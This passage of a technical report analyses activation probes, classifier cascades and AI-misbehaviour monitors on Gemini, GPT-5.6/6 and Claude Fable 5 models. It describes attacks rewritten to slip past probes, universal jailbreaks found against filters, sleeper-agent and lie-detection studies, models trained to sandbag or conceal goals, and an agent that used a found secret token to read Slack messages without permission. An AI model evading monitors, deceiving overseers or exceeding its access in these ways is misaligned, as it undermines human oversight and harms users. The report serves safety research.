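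A cascade can have a lower error than either of its parts. The best version sent about 8% of prompts to Flash, although the figure in an appendix is about 3%. At another setting, the cascade still had a lower error than Flash alone while using about a fiftieth of the compute. But the researchers found the best settings by comparing results on the test prompts, which may make the cascade look slightly better than it is. The error bars for most settings also overlap.

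Unlike Anthropic's system, this cascade can use the probe's score alone either to flag a request or to clear it. There is no further check when a defender's question scores above the upper threshold or a disguised attack scores below the lower one.

### Attacks designed to get past the probe

The new designs did not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. The rolling-attention probe missed 42.5% of the attacks rewritten as stories, compared with 43.4% for the ordinary attention probe. A few probes caught far more of these attacks, but only by flagging a large share of harmless prompts.

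Rewriting an attack can make it harmless, in which case the filter isn't wrong to let it through. The researchers therefore had an automated judge compare Gemini's answer to the rewritten attack with the answer that a version without safety training gave to the original request. A rewritten attack counted only if Gemini's answer was at least as harmful.

In an earlier version of the test, the attacking model had ten turns and learned after each one whether it had got past the monitor and whether Gemini had given a harmful answer. This feedback brought no advantage over making ten fresh first attempts. If M of N first attempts at a request succeed, the chance that at least one of T independent attempts succeeds is

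1 − (1 − M/N)^T.

At a success rate of 5 in 20, an attacker who tried ten times would succeed at least once about 94% of the time. A filter that stops most attempts may therefore offer little protection against someone who can keep trying, unless the operator also monitors accounts for repeated alarms.

In the final test, the attacking model made a single attempt with no feedback. The researchers had used AlphaEvolve to improve its instructions, which raised its success rate from 20% to 26%. Skilled people with more time might do better, so the worst-case miss rates are probably higher than the published ones.

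The probes also read only the prompt and earlier conversation, so they can miss a request that Gemini decodes only while answering. Kramár and colleagues left probing Gemini's outputs for future work. They also didn't compare their single-layer probes with Anthropic's, which use every layer.

### Refitting the probe to a new model

A probe's weights apply to only one layer of one model. When Google replaces the model, its engineers can keep the labelled prompts, the probe design and the training software, but they have to run the prompts through the new model, save the activations, retrain the probe and choose new thresholds. They also have to reset the cascade, because the probe may be unsure about different prompts. Duan's low-compute realignment might avoid some of this work after fine-tuning, but it may not work for a new model with a different architecture.

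Training a probe for a new model takes less work than setting its thresholds and testing it. Even if each of the 3,175 training examples were 10,000 tokens long, the model would process only about 32 million tokens to produce the activations. The 1,014 long harmless prompts used for setting thresholds and testing average more than 900,000 tokens each, for a total of over 900 million. The engineers would also need to repeat the attacks, since a jailbreak that failed on the old model may work on the new one.

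The designs seem to carry over to other models better than the weights. The researchers tested them on Gemma 2, a smaller open model, with tasks such as classifying news and moral judgements. The attention probe and AlphaEvolve's designs again did well. But the training and test data for each task were similar, so these results don't show how the designs would handle long prompts on another model.

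In September 2026, Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, a new frontier model for coding, office work and cyber defence (Kavukcuoglu, 2026). The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (Google, 2026) has separate sections on how well the safeguards cover cyber misuse and how well they withstand jailbreaks. The error rates for Gemini 2.5 Flash are a poor guide to the newer system, even if it uses probes of the same design.

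### When a probe is the better choice

Josh Engels, a co-author of the paper who works on DeepMind's interpretability team, thinks a language model is usually a better classifier than a probe. This was his personal view, and he named four possible exceptions.

Efficiency is the main argument for Google's probes, and the cascade results support it. Another reason to use probes is safety when people may not be able to trust a model's output, for example when they are checking whether it is deceiving them.

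Engels also thinks a probe can help when the model has the relevant knowledge but nobody can find an instruction that brings it out. The labelled examples then teach the probe what the operator wants. Kramár and colleagues could not improve on their original instruction, which fits this explanation, although on some kinds of attack the probe drew out less of that knowledge than Flash's own verdicts did. Labelled examples can also teach a probe the wrong thing, such as a habit of phrasing, as Wang and colleagues' probes show.

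The last exception is calibration, or how closely a classifier's stated confidence matches how often it is right. A model may contain useful information about its own uncertainty, but its answers about it may be inaccurate. This matters in a cascade because the first filter has to identify the cases it is likely to get wrong. The prompted Gemini models returned only a verdict, while the probe produced a score that the researchers could use to decide which prompts needed a closer look.

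## Filters on GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5

In July 2026, OpenAI, like Google, put filters on its models' activations. In its new GPT-5.6 family, it added them to Sol, the flagship, and Terra, a cheaper version, but not to Luna, the fastest and cheapest model. A month earlier, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 with filters it had deliberately set to block far more harmless requests than those on its previous models. Both companies were responding to models that had become much better at cyberattacks and biology.

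### A topic classifier and a reasoning monitor

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the three models, describes a cascade that covers every conversation with them. A fast classifier first checks only whether a message concerns cybersecurity, biology or chemistry. If it does, the conversation goes to a safety reasoner, the kind of reasoning guard that OpenAI already used on other products. The reasoner assigns the model's response to a category in a list of threats and blocks it if that category is high-risk.

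A small model can do the first job because a topic is easier to recognise than harm. The topic classifier doesn't have to distinguish photosynthesis from growing a dangerous virus, since both are biology. But this means the reasoner has to examine a lot of harmless science.

The reasoner seems to be a capable judge. In OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*, the internal version of gpt-oss-safeguard scored 81.3 on ToxicChat, while GPT-5, a much more general model, scored 81.0 with reasoning. The topic classifier is the weaker part. If it reads only text, it might mistake a conversation about chemicals for a recipe when they are called "food flavorings", as they were in some attacks on Anthropic's first classifiers.

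### Activation classifiers that can pause an answer

OpenAI uses activation classifiers in two places on Sol and Terra. One group works alongside the older topic classifiers to identify topics, and a flag from any of them sends the conversation to the reasoner. The activation classifiers could help detect disguised topics. To give useful advice about a chemical under a false name, the model has to work out which chemical the user means, and its activations may reveal the topic even if the text doesn't. OpenAI hasn't published how often the activation classifiers catch something that the older ones miss.

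The other group monitors the model while it writes, in what OpenAI calls higher-risk uses. If the model's activations suggest that it may be about to produce harmful content, the system stops sending text to the user while a separate check decides whether the content is harmful. If it is, the system blocks the answer. Otherwise, it resumes sending the text.

An activation classifier therefore can't block an answer by itself. A false alarm only makes the user wait through a pause, so OpenAI can make the classifier sensitive. In Anthropic's January 2026 design, by contrast, Cunningham and colleagues let the probe's score count towards the final decision.

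OpenAI trains and tunes the activation classifiers separately for each model. It doesn't disclose which layers they read, what examples they learned from or where it set the thresholds. Some of this may be in a report that OpenAI keeps private because parts of it could help attackers.

OpenAI also trains the model's refusals separately from the classifiers, so that the two are less likely to fail together. This should prevent mistakes caused by shared training data, but it may help less with an activation classifier, which depends on the same internal representations as the refusals. Karne found that a model and a probe on its activations often missed the same requests.

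Without filters, Sol gave a safe response to 94.3% of OpenAI's most severe biology prompts, compared with 95.8% for GPT-5.5, so the filters had slightly more unsafe responses to catch. Sol also refused only about 1% of harmless biology questions, down from 8%.

### What OpenAI measured

According to OpenAI, Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models. Better detection alone could explain this increase only if the earlier filters caught less than a tenth of harmful activity, since no filter can catch more than all of it. Otherwise, much of the increase must come from a broader definition of what to block, a greater willingness to block doubtful cases, or a change in what users asked for.

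OpenAI's explanation supports this. The company describes the new settings as more conservative and accepts that they will obstruct some legitimate users, who can retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model. OpenAI also restricts some dual-use work, which could serve either defence or attack, to people in its trusted access programmes.

The system card also gives the share of harmful test cases that the cascade caught. The test set combined difficult cases from real traffic, conversations picked out by OpenAI's investigators, and synthetic examples. The last column below is a calculation of what the combined figure would be if the checks on prompts and answers failed independently.

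| Domain | Caught in the prompt | Caught in the answer | Caught overall | Overall, if failures were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% | 98.7% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% | 94.9% |

OpenAI doesn't define the overall figure, but it is higher than the other two, so it probably includes every case that either check caught. If so, checking the prompt as well as the answer added less than one percentage point in cybersecurity. Most of the cases that got past one check also got past the other, and about a fifth of all cases got past both.

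These figures can't show how much the activation classifiers contributed, because OpenAI published one set of results, without separate figures for Luna, which has no activation classifiers. Comparing Sol with Luna would still be imperfect, since the models write different answers. The most useful test would run Sol with the activation classifiers on and off, at the same false positive rate. OpenAI also gives no false positive rate for the published results.

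### Attacks on the complete system

OpenAI worries most about universal jailbreaks, for much the same reason as Anthropic. A serious cyberattack takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model, and finding a separate jailbreak for each would be slow and laborious.

OpenAI therefore searched for universal jailbreaks automatically, using more than 700,000 GPU hours. It tested the best one on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model completed 83.0% of the tasks, compared with 83.6% without a jailbreak, so the attack barely reduced the model's abilities. With the safeguards on, the jailbroken model completed 10.0%. After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards against the jailbreaks it had found, the model completed none.

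The fall from 83% to 10% is good evidence that the safeguards as a whole make a large difference. The fall from 10% to zero is weaker evidence, because OpenAI already knew the attack and had worked to stop it.

AISI, the British institute, did much better against the safeguards, finding universal jailbreaks for cyber tasks in every round of testing, often within hours. The jailbreaks seemed to leave the model's abilities intact, and some allowed long tasks such as discovering vulnerabilities and writing programs to exploit them. OpenAI worked to block each jailbreak, but AISI expected further testing to find more like them.

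Unlike an ordinary attacker, AISI received the exact wording of the policy, the reasoner's written reasoning and immediate feedback on how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. How quickly it succeeded is therefore hard to compare with the 1,736 hours that attackers spent without finding a universal jailbreak for Anthropic's January system, which guarded a different domain and gave them no such access. But AISI's success does show that reading activations did not make OpenAI's system secure against skilled people who could see how it classified their attempts.

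### GPT-6 Astra

For GPT-6 Astra, its next major release, OpenAI kept the two-stage cascade and retrained the activation classifiers. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, describes their design in almost identical terms. OpenAI also added a monitor that checks the model's reasoning and actions for misbehaviour, although it found that Astra's reasoning revealed less than GPT-5.6 Sol's. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, released later that month, kept the safeguards of their GPT-5.6 namesakes. The filters may differ on the models covered by OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November.

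OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) attributes GPT-5.6's greater robustness to the activation classifiers and to better coverage of jailbreaks found by automated search, but does not say how much each contributed. For Astra, the company concentrated on teaching the model itself to refuse, which was the biggest change, and on letting the safeguards use information from several conversations.

OpenAI tested the refusals without filters, so the filters can't account for the improvement. Astra refused 91.5% of a fixed set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On the most severe biology jailbreaks, Astra refused 98.2% and Sol 10.3%. These gaps exaggerate the difference in ordinary use, because automated attackers wrote the prompts to defeat earlier models. However, half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in Astra's training, so Astra had not simply learned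 to recognise one attacker's style.

SecureBio, an organisation that studies biological risks, tested Astra together with its safeguards. For SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, by contrast, OpenAI switched off its biology filters so that the testers could measure the model's abilities. With safeguards on, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for Sol. It also answered fewer of the harmless requests, 95.3% compared with Sol's 99%.

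Some of that improvement may therefore reflect a stricter boundary. The same training that made Astra refuse more severe requests also made Astra itself refuse about 2% of OpenAI's harmless biology questions, twice Sol's rate. OpenAI also retrained the activation classifiers for Astra, so their behavior may have changed too. SecureBio's two percentages don't separate these causes.

Four private companies also attacked Astra's safeguards. They were told which stage had blocked them, but found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. In its own searches, OpenAI found new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, and took measures against them. The safeguard results for Astra include no new test by AISI, which had been the most successful attacker of GPT-5.6.

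The effect of access rules is much easier to measure. Daybreak Blue is OpenAI's form of model access for vetted security workers. On a set of tasks that involved writing a small exploit to prove that a vulnerability was real, Astra completed 2.4% with standard access and 92% with Daybreak Blue. On exercises that simulate an attack with the owner's permission, the figure rose from 7.4% to 76.9%.

The standard safeguards stop nearly all of this work, even when the person asking is a defender. Reading the model's activations more accurately would not solve that problem, because the model usually can't verify who the user is either. OpenAI also makes Astra stricter depending on who is asking, so it refuses more for accounts that the company considers high-risk.

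### The wide margin on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic built Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 from the same underlying model. It gave Mythos, which had fewer safeguards, only to selected partners for defensive security work. It released Fable to the public on June 9, 2026, with classifiers that check both user requests and the model's outputs.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets these classifiers to let through only requests that look clearly safe. The classifiers therefore block some requests that are probably harmless, which Anthropic calls a safety margin. If an attacker manages to shift the boundary slightly, the extra requests that get through will mostly be harmless ones from this margin. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

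In a later post, Anthropic sorted cybersecurity requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a network by breaking into it, writing exploits | Block, until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a margin |
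| Benign | Debugging, repairing known flaws, analysing malware | Allow, though some false alarms will occur |

One of these distinctions is especially hard for a filter to apply. Anthropic wants Fable to find vulnerabilities that other widely available models could also find, but not those that only Fable could find. A request to review some code looks the same in either case, and nobody knows how well hidden the flaws are until someone finds them, so an input-only filter has almost no information to tell the two cases apart. A response-based filter can examine the flaw that Fable found, but it still has to estimate whether another widely available model would have found it.

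To make that estimate, the operator has to know how Fable's abilities compare with those of other models, which Fable's activations can't show. The comparison changes whenever a competitor releases a better model. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks also depends on what else is available. A jailbreak that gives an attacker nothing beyond existing tools gets the lowest rating, even if it completely defeated the filter.

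### Sending blocked requests to a weaker model

When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the user gets an answer from a less capable Claude model. Anthropic calls this a fallback. In July, blocked cyber requests went to Claude Opus 4.8, and by August, blocked biology requests were going to Claude Opus 5. OpenAI's retry option is similar, except that the user has to choose it.

A fallback makes a wide margin easier to justify because a false alarm does less damage. Suppose that a request has probability p of being harmful. Diverting it to a weaker model is worthwhile if

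p × (H − h) > (1 − p) × c,

where H is the harm that the strong model's answer would do in the hands of an attacker, h is the harm that the weaker model's answer would do, and c is what a harmless user loses by getting the weaker answer. For an outright refusal, h is zero, but c is larger.

Suppose, using invented figures, that refusing a harmless user causes a loss of 1 and a harmful answer from the strong model causes a loss of 1,000. Refusing is then better than letting the strong model answer if the chance of harm is above about 1 in 1,000. If the weaker model would do a fifth of the harm, and diverting a harmless user causes a tenth of the loss that refusing does, diverting is better than letting the strong model answer above about 1 in 8,000. The operator can therefore reasonably divert many requests that it shouldn't refuse.

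Diverting a request to a weaker model achieves nothing if that model could do just as much harm, because H − h is then zero. Anthropic therefore has to reconsider the arrangement whenever it upgrades the fallback model. It says Opus 5 is less capable than Fable in biology and can't help a malicious user as much.

### The new cyber classifier in July

Three days after Fable 5's release, the US government imposed export controls on it and Mythos 5. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used it to find several software vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day.

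Anthropic had trained a new classifier in the meantime, which blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Like OpenAI's reduction from 10% to zero, this result is for a known attack and is weak evidence about new ones. The new classifier also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, but Anthropic didn't publish how many more.

Anthropic considered the Amazon finding minor because much weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. One of them was Opus 4.8, which now receives the blocked requests, so the fallback may do very little to prevent this behaviour unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards stop the request. The block makes more sense as part of the safety margin, since a classifier that stops this kind of request is also more likely to stop a similar but more dangerous one.

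According to Anthropic, researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, tested the classifiers from before and after the change and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". This assessment is hard to interpret because Anthropic gives no figures from the tests, and its description of CAISI's view is weaker evidence than a report by CAISI would be. Anthropic also said that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, though experts were still looking for one.

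### The narrower biology classifier in August

Fable 5's first biology filter worked more like OpenAI's topic classifier than like a filter that assesses harm. Anthropic launched the model with almost all biology requests blocked, including questions about symptoms and laboratory results. The company preferred this to delaying the model by weeks or months while it developed a more precise filter.

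On August 7, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a replacement classifier that reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. Anthropic had rewritten the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail. Experts inside and outside the company commented on the changes, and Anthropic then generated new training data from the constitution and retrained the classifier. Requests about virology, toxicology and the design of molecules still went to Opus 5, so professional biologists gained much less than patients, students and doctors.

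An 85% reduction in fallbacks could come from a filter that identifies harmful requests more accurately, one that is more lenient, or one that is both. If the old filter diverted 1,000 biology requests, 10 of them harmful, the new one would divert 150. If it still caught all 10, the harmful share of diverted requests would rise from 1% to about 7%. But the reduction would also be 85% if it caught only five.

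Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally responded to harmful and dual-use research, but it published no catch rate for either version. It says it both improved the classifier's ability to recognise subtle differences and moved the boundary to let more harmless requests through. Because the first filter blocked nearly everything in biology, clearer rules could help considerably without much loss of protection.

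The explanation doesn't mention any new access to Fable's internals. In its three posts on these classifiers, Anthropic doesn't state whether they read text, activations or both. It calls them smaller AI systems that accompany the model, which suggests separate guard models but could also loosely describe a cascade that starts with a probe. Its account of how it retrained the biology classifier doesn't settle the question either. The probe in the January system learned from a text classifier's scores, so better rules and examples could have improved a probe as well as a guard model.

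## Monitors for a model that may itself misbehave

The filters on GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 are meant to stop users from misusing the models. But a model working as an agent can also do harm that nobody requested. OpenAI found examples when it simulated how GPT-6 Astra would handle OpenAI employees' past coding tasks. In one, the user wanted to know why notifications were arriving twice. Astra found a secret access token in a running service's settings and used it to read Slack messages without asking permission. OpenAI's monitor flagged misconduct at least this serious in 34 of 54,218 tasks.

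A monitor that checks whether a model is misbehaving relies almost entirely on evidence the model itself produces: its actions, its written reasoning and its activations. This differs from monitoring for misuse by a user, where the model's answer and activations are evidence about someone else's request.

### Actions, written reasoning and activations

A separate language model can monitor an agent by reading a log of what it did, such as the commands it ran and the files it changed. The monitor doesn't need to know how the agent works inside, but it has to understand the task well enough to tell misconduct from honest work. OpenAI expects highly destructive actions to be obvious from the log. Deliberately poor work is much harder to identify, because the log may look the same if the agent lacked the ability. An agent more capable than its monitor could also write code with a flaw that the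 monitor can't find. Even a stronger monitor may miss harm that appears only later, as in the theorem on output filters.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. This text, called the chain of thought, can show that an apparent mistake was deliberate. When OpenAI tested a less capable model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as a monitor for Astra, Sol did substantially better when it could read the chain of thought than when it saw only the actions. Such a monitor doesn't need the agent's activations, but the operator has to know whether the written reasoning reflects what drives the agent's behaviour. A more capable agent may also be able to do more without writing its reasoning down.

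OpenAI found that Astra's chain of thought gives monitors substantially less evidence of misbehaviour than its earlier models' chains of thought did. It released Astra anyway, because Astra respected safety and security restrictions more often than Sol in its tests. OpenAI's production monitor uses actions as well as reasoning, and the company extended it to all outside use of Astra with tools. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concludes that the company needs ways to audit models beyond reading their chain of thought. OpenAI is investigating activation monitoring and confessions, in which a model reports its own misconduct. It also says it will not let the evidence from chains of thought decline beyond a certain limit without new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations.

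A monitor that uses activations doesn't depend on the model writing down its reasoning, but it has to be fitted to that model using examples of honest and dishonest behaviour. Because the monitor relies on the model's own processing, it may remain effective as the model becomes more capable. OpenAI already uses activation classifiers against misuse, but labelling a conversation as biology is much easier than labelling a statement as a lie.

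### Early probes for planted behaviour and lies

In 2024, Anthropic tested probes on "sleeper agents", models it had trained to behave normally until a trigger appeared in the prompt, and then to write insecure code or insult the user. It trained the probes on simple pairs in which a question such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" had the answer "yes" in one version and "no" in the other. These examples contained neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour.

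A linear probe trained to separate the two answers predicted when the sleeper agents would misbehave, with an AUROC above 0.99. Anthropic found that the coming misbehaviour stood out strongly in the activations, perhaps because of how the company had planted it. The test is therefore weak evidence about misconduct that develops unintentionally.

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, built probes to detect lies in 2025. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) describes the method, which combines factual statements with instructions that tell the model to be either honest or deceptive. The last five words of each statement are removed, so the training activations come from before the model has completed it. The probe uses one layer, and in use the detector averages the probe's scores over the whole answer.

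Apollo reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers at a false positive rate of 1%. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this only by copying an apparent error in the published code. The probe classifies whole answers, but the code set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens. When they set the threshold from the scores of whole answers instead, the catch rate fell to 73.2%.

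*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) gives a third figure. Its reproduction on Llama 3.3 70B caught 86.7% at the same false positive rate, which the paper describes as matching Apollo's result. The probe ranked most answers correctly (its AUROC was 0.963), so much of the disagreement between the figures may come from the choice of threshold. According to Cooney and colleagues, Apollo had warned that small changes, such as using a different layer, could greatly change the catch rate.

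### A larger set of examples

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) tried to improve such probes with far more training data. They labelled "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model believes to be false, and avoided the word "deception" because it implies an intention that is hard to establish. In most training examples, the conversation contains the evidence against the statement, so the label is the same whichever model processes the example.

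The dataset has 163,016 conversations, half of them containing a knowing falsehood. The researchers made about three-quarters of them by adding a question to an existing conversation. For instance, the assistant gives an honest or a deceptive answer, the user asks whether it was accurate, and the assistant says yes or no. The dataset includes all four combinations. A deceptive answer followed by an admission counts as honest, because only the last reply matters. The probe therefore can't succeed by learning that "yes" means a lie, or that every reply in a deceptive conversation is false.

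Another 18% came from models that the researchers had placed in deception games, told or pressured to lie, or given a long conversation in which the assistant had already behaved badly. The researchers needed these methods because models rarely lie without encouragement.

The main test, SHADE-Arena, gave agents an ordinary task to complete with software tools. In half of the 700 runs for each agent, the agent also had instructions to carry out a hidden side task that the user hadn't requested. After each step, the researchers added the question "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They then supplied both possible answers in turn and calculated

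suspicion score = probe score for "No" − probe score for "Yes".

Suppose that after a secret action the probe gives "No" a score of 0.9 and "Yes" a score of 0.2. The suspicion score is the difference, 0.7. If an honest step in a task that looks alarming gives "No" 0.6 and "Yes" 0.7, the suspicion score is −0.1. The subtraction removes suspicion that the setting adds to both answers. The agent also can't avoid detection by choosing a convenient reply, because the researchers supply the replies.

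The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best text monitor limited to actions. The difference was much larger at a false positive rate of 1%. On SHADE-Arena and a second set of tests, the best probe on Qwen3.5-397B flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after misconduct began than Kimi K3 did as a separate monitor. That probe has about 3 million weights, while Qwen3.5-397B has 397 billion.

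The commercial text monitors' own safeguards interfered with their monitoring. Claude Opus 5.5 refused, or Anthropic's systems blocked, about 5% of the harmless steps. Hollinsworth and colleagues counted these as alarms, so Opus could not get its false positive rate down to 1%. But when Kimi K3 was the agent in SHADE-Arena, GPT-6.1 Sol flagged more bad steps than any probe at a 1% false positive rate. This is an exception to the paper's claim that its probes outperformed every text monitor that saw only the agent's actions.

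A false positive rate of 1% per step also adds up over a run. The runs of the three largest agents averaged about 34 steps. If false alarms were independent, 29% of honest runs of that length would set off at least one. False alarms probably cluster in certain runs, which would lower the figure. Having many steps also helps the monitor, because it needs to catch only one bad step to stop the agent. But the researchers set the thresholds using the same harmless steps on which they measured false alarms, so the rate could be higher in use. They acknowledge that false alarms may be a problem in practice.

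*AgentDecept* (2026) shows that a detector can catch far fewer cases when its threshold is stricter. Its probe used a stand-in model, GLM-4.7-Flash, to process records of Gemini agents' actions. For agents that falsified information, the AUROC was 0.979. The probe caught 56.8% of these cases when it flagged 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when it flagged 1%.

### Lies that nobody requested

The agents in SHADE-Arena misbehaved because the researchers had told them to. A probe could learn to detect the effects of such an instruction without being able to detect a lie that the model tells unprompted. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) found this pattern in a detector that separated truthful answers almost perfectly from instructed deception but barely from spontaneous deception. Only 271 of 2,979 deceptive answers from the smaller of two Llama models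 were spontaneous, as were 122 of 2,928 from the larger one, so a single score for all the deceptive answers would hide most of this failure.

Cooney and colleagues instead trained 13 test models to conceal something. Some acted on a fixed belief about the user's gender but denied knowing it. Others deliberately did badly at mathematics in English, but not in other languages. The table compares results for these models with those for models told to lie. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so guessing gives 0.5.

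| Detector | Evidence used | Balanced accuracy, instructed lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro as a judge | Chain of thought and answer | 0.95–0.97 | 0.82 |
| Apollo's method | Activations during the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | Activations at the reply to a follow-up question | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | Probabilities of "yes" and "no" for 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

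Part of the judge's lead comes from how the test cases were chosen. To make sure that the models were lying, Cooney and colleagues kept only cases in which the chain of thought showed the hidden belief. This made the lies easier to detect for a judge that could read the chain of thought.

Hollinsworth and colleagues tested their probes on seven of these models and one of their own. A new design, which combines activations from several layers and many tokens, had a median AUROC of 0.91, compared with 0.75 for the "Did you lie?" probe in the earlier study. More varied training data and the use of several layers may explain the improvement, but the two studies used different questions and selected the lies differently. A much simpler method, comparing the probabilities that the model gave to admitting and denying the hidden goal, also had a median of 0.91, so the activations typically added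 little.

The researchers' own test model promoted a fictional company, Bird Labs, to business customers and denied doing so. It behaved normally with users on a free plan. The probe caught 94% of the false denials to business customers at a false positive rate of 2%, but it flagged only 2% of the denials when free users asked the same question. The model may not have represented the hidden goal in those conversations. An auditor who posed as a free user would learn nothing from the probe about how the model treated businesses.

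Political censorship offers more natural examples, because models developed in China often repeat their government's position on sensitive subjects without researchers telling them to. The probes separated false answers from truthful ones with an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every model but the smallest. However, the test included only answers that a judge had rated as clearly false or clearly truthful, which made it easier than a test on all answers.

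Cooney and colleagues point out a circularity in all such tests. To label an answer as a lie, researchers must first establish that the model believes something else, which is itself a form of lie detection. The tests can therefore include only lies that researchers can already identify. A probe's performance on those lies may be a poor guide to its performance on lies that no other method can find.

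### How independent the monitor is

A separate monitor performs its own calculations, so the agent can influence it only through what the agent writes and does. But the monitor may share the agent's weaknesses if the two were trained similarly. For example, an operator who had only models developed in China could not expect one to flag another's censored answers. The researchers used a Claude model as the judge because it didn't share the censorship.

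A second copy of the protected model can be a useful judge of jailbreaks, but it is a poor monitor when the model itself may misbehave, because the copy would share any bad goal the original had. An operator may have to rely on a weaker model that it has more reason to trust, and that model may be unable to follow long technical work.

A probe depends more heavily on the model it monitors. It requires the model's activations to differ when the model lies, though it doesn't require the model's output to be honest. Training can change those activations, and even ordinary fine-tuning disrupted many of Duan's probes.

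The danger is greater if developers use the monitor's verdicts to train the model, because the model can get a better verdict either by no longer lying or by telling lies the monitor misses. The same risk arises when the monitor reads the model's written reasoning, and Hollinsworth and colleagues note that AI companies have accidentally put this kind of training pressure on the chain of thought several times.

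*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* used a lie detector to help supervise preference learning, which trains a model towards the answers its developers prefer. The detector was a probe that used the model's activations from before this training. A new probe, built entirely from the trained model's activations, gave the same rate of undetected deception within the margin of error, so the training doesn't seem to have made the activations less revealing. This result covers two Llama models, and longer training or a more capable model could have a different effect. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping at least one monitor out of training.

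### Probes at both stages of a cascade

Serious misconduct is rare enough that a probe shouldn't act alone. If all 34 of OpenAI's flags were correct, about 0.06% of the tasks involved serious misconduct. If a probe caught every case and wrongly flagged 1% of the other tasks, only about 6% of its flags would be correct. A cascade can pass the flagged tasks to a language model, which examines the actions and the chain of thought.

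Developers usually think of probes as the first stage of such a cascade, but a different probe could also help at the second stage. The first probe would screen everything, as in the cascades against misuse. The second would give the language model extra evidence about the flagged tasks, for example by scoring each sentence for signs of lying. Developers should judge the first probe by its catch rate at a fixed false positive rate, and the second by how much it improves the language model's verdicts.

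A probe score could also make those verdicts worse if the language model gave it too much weight. Every task that reaches the second stage already has a high score from the first probe, so a similar score from the second adds little new evidence. Showing the language model only which sentences score higher than the rest of the transcript could avoid counting the same evidence twice. There is little evidence so far that this kind of help works. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite mixed results from comparisons of probes with text monitors, including a study in which access to a model's internals did not help an AI agent audit it.

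The second probe can't help with lies that the first one misses. To find out what the first probe misses, an operator could also send the language model a random sample of unflagged tasks. But with misconduct in 0.06% of tasks, a sample of 1,000 would contain fewer than one case on average, so the sample would have to be large.
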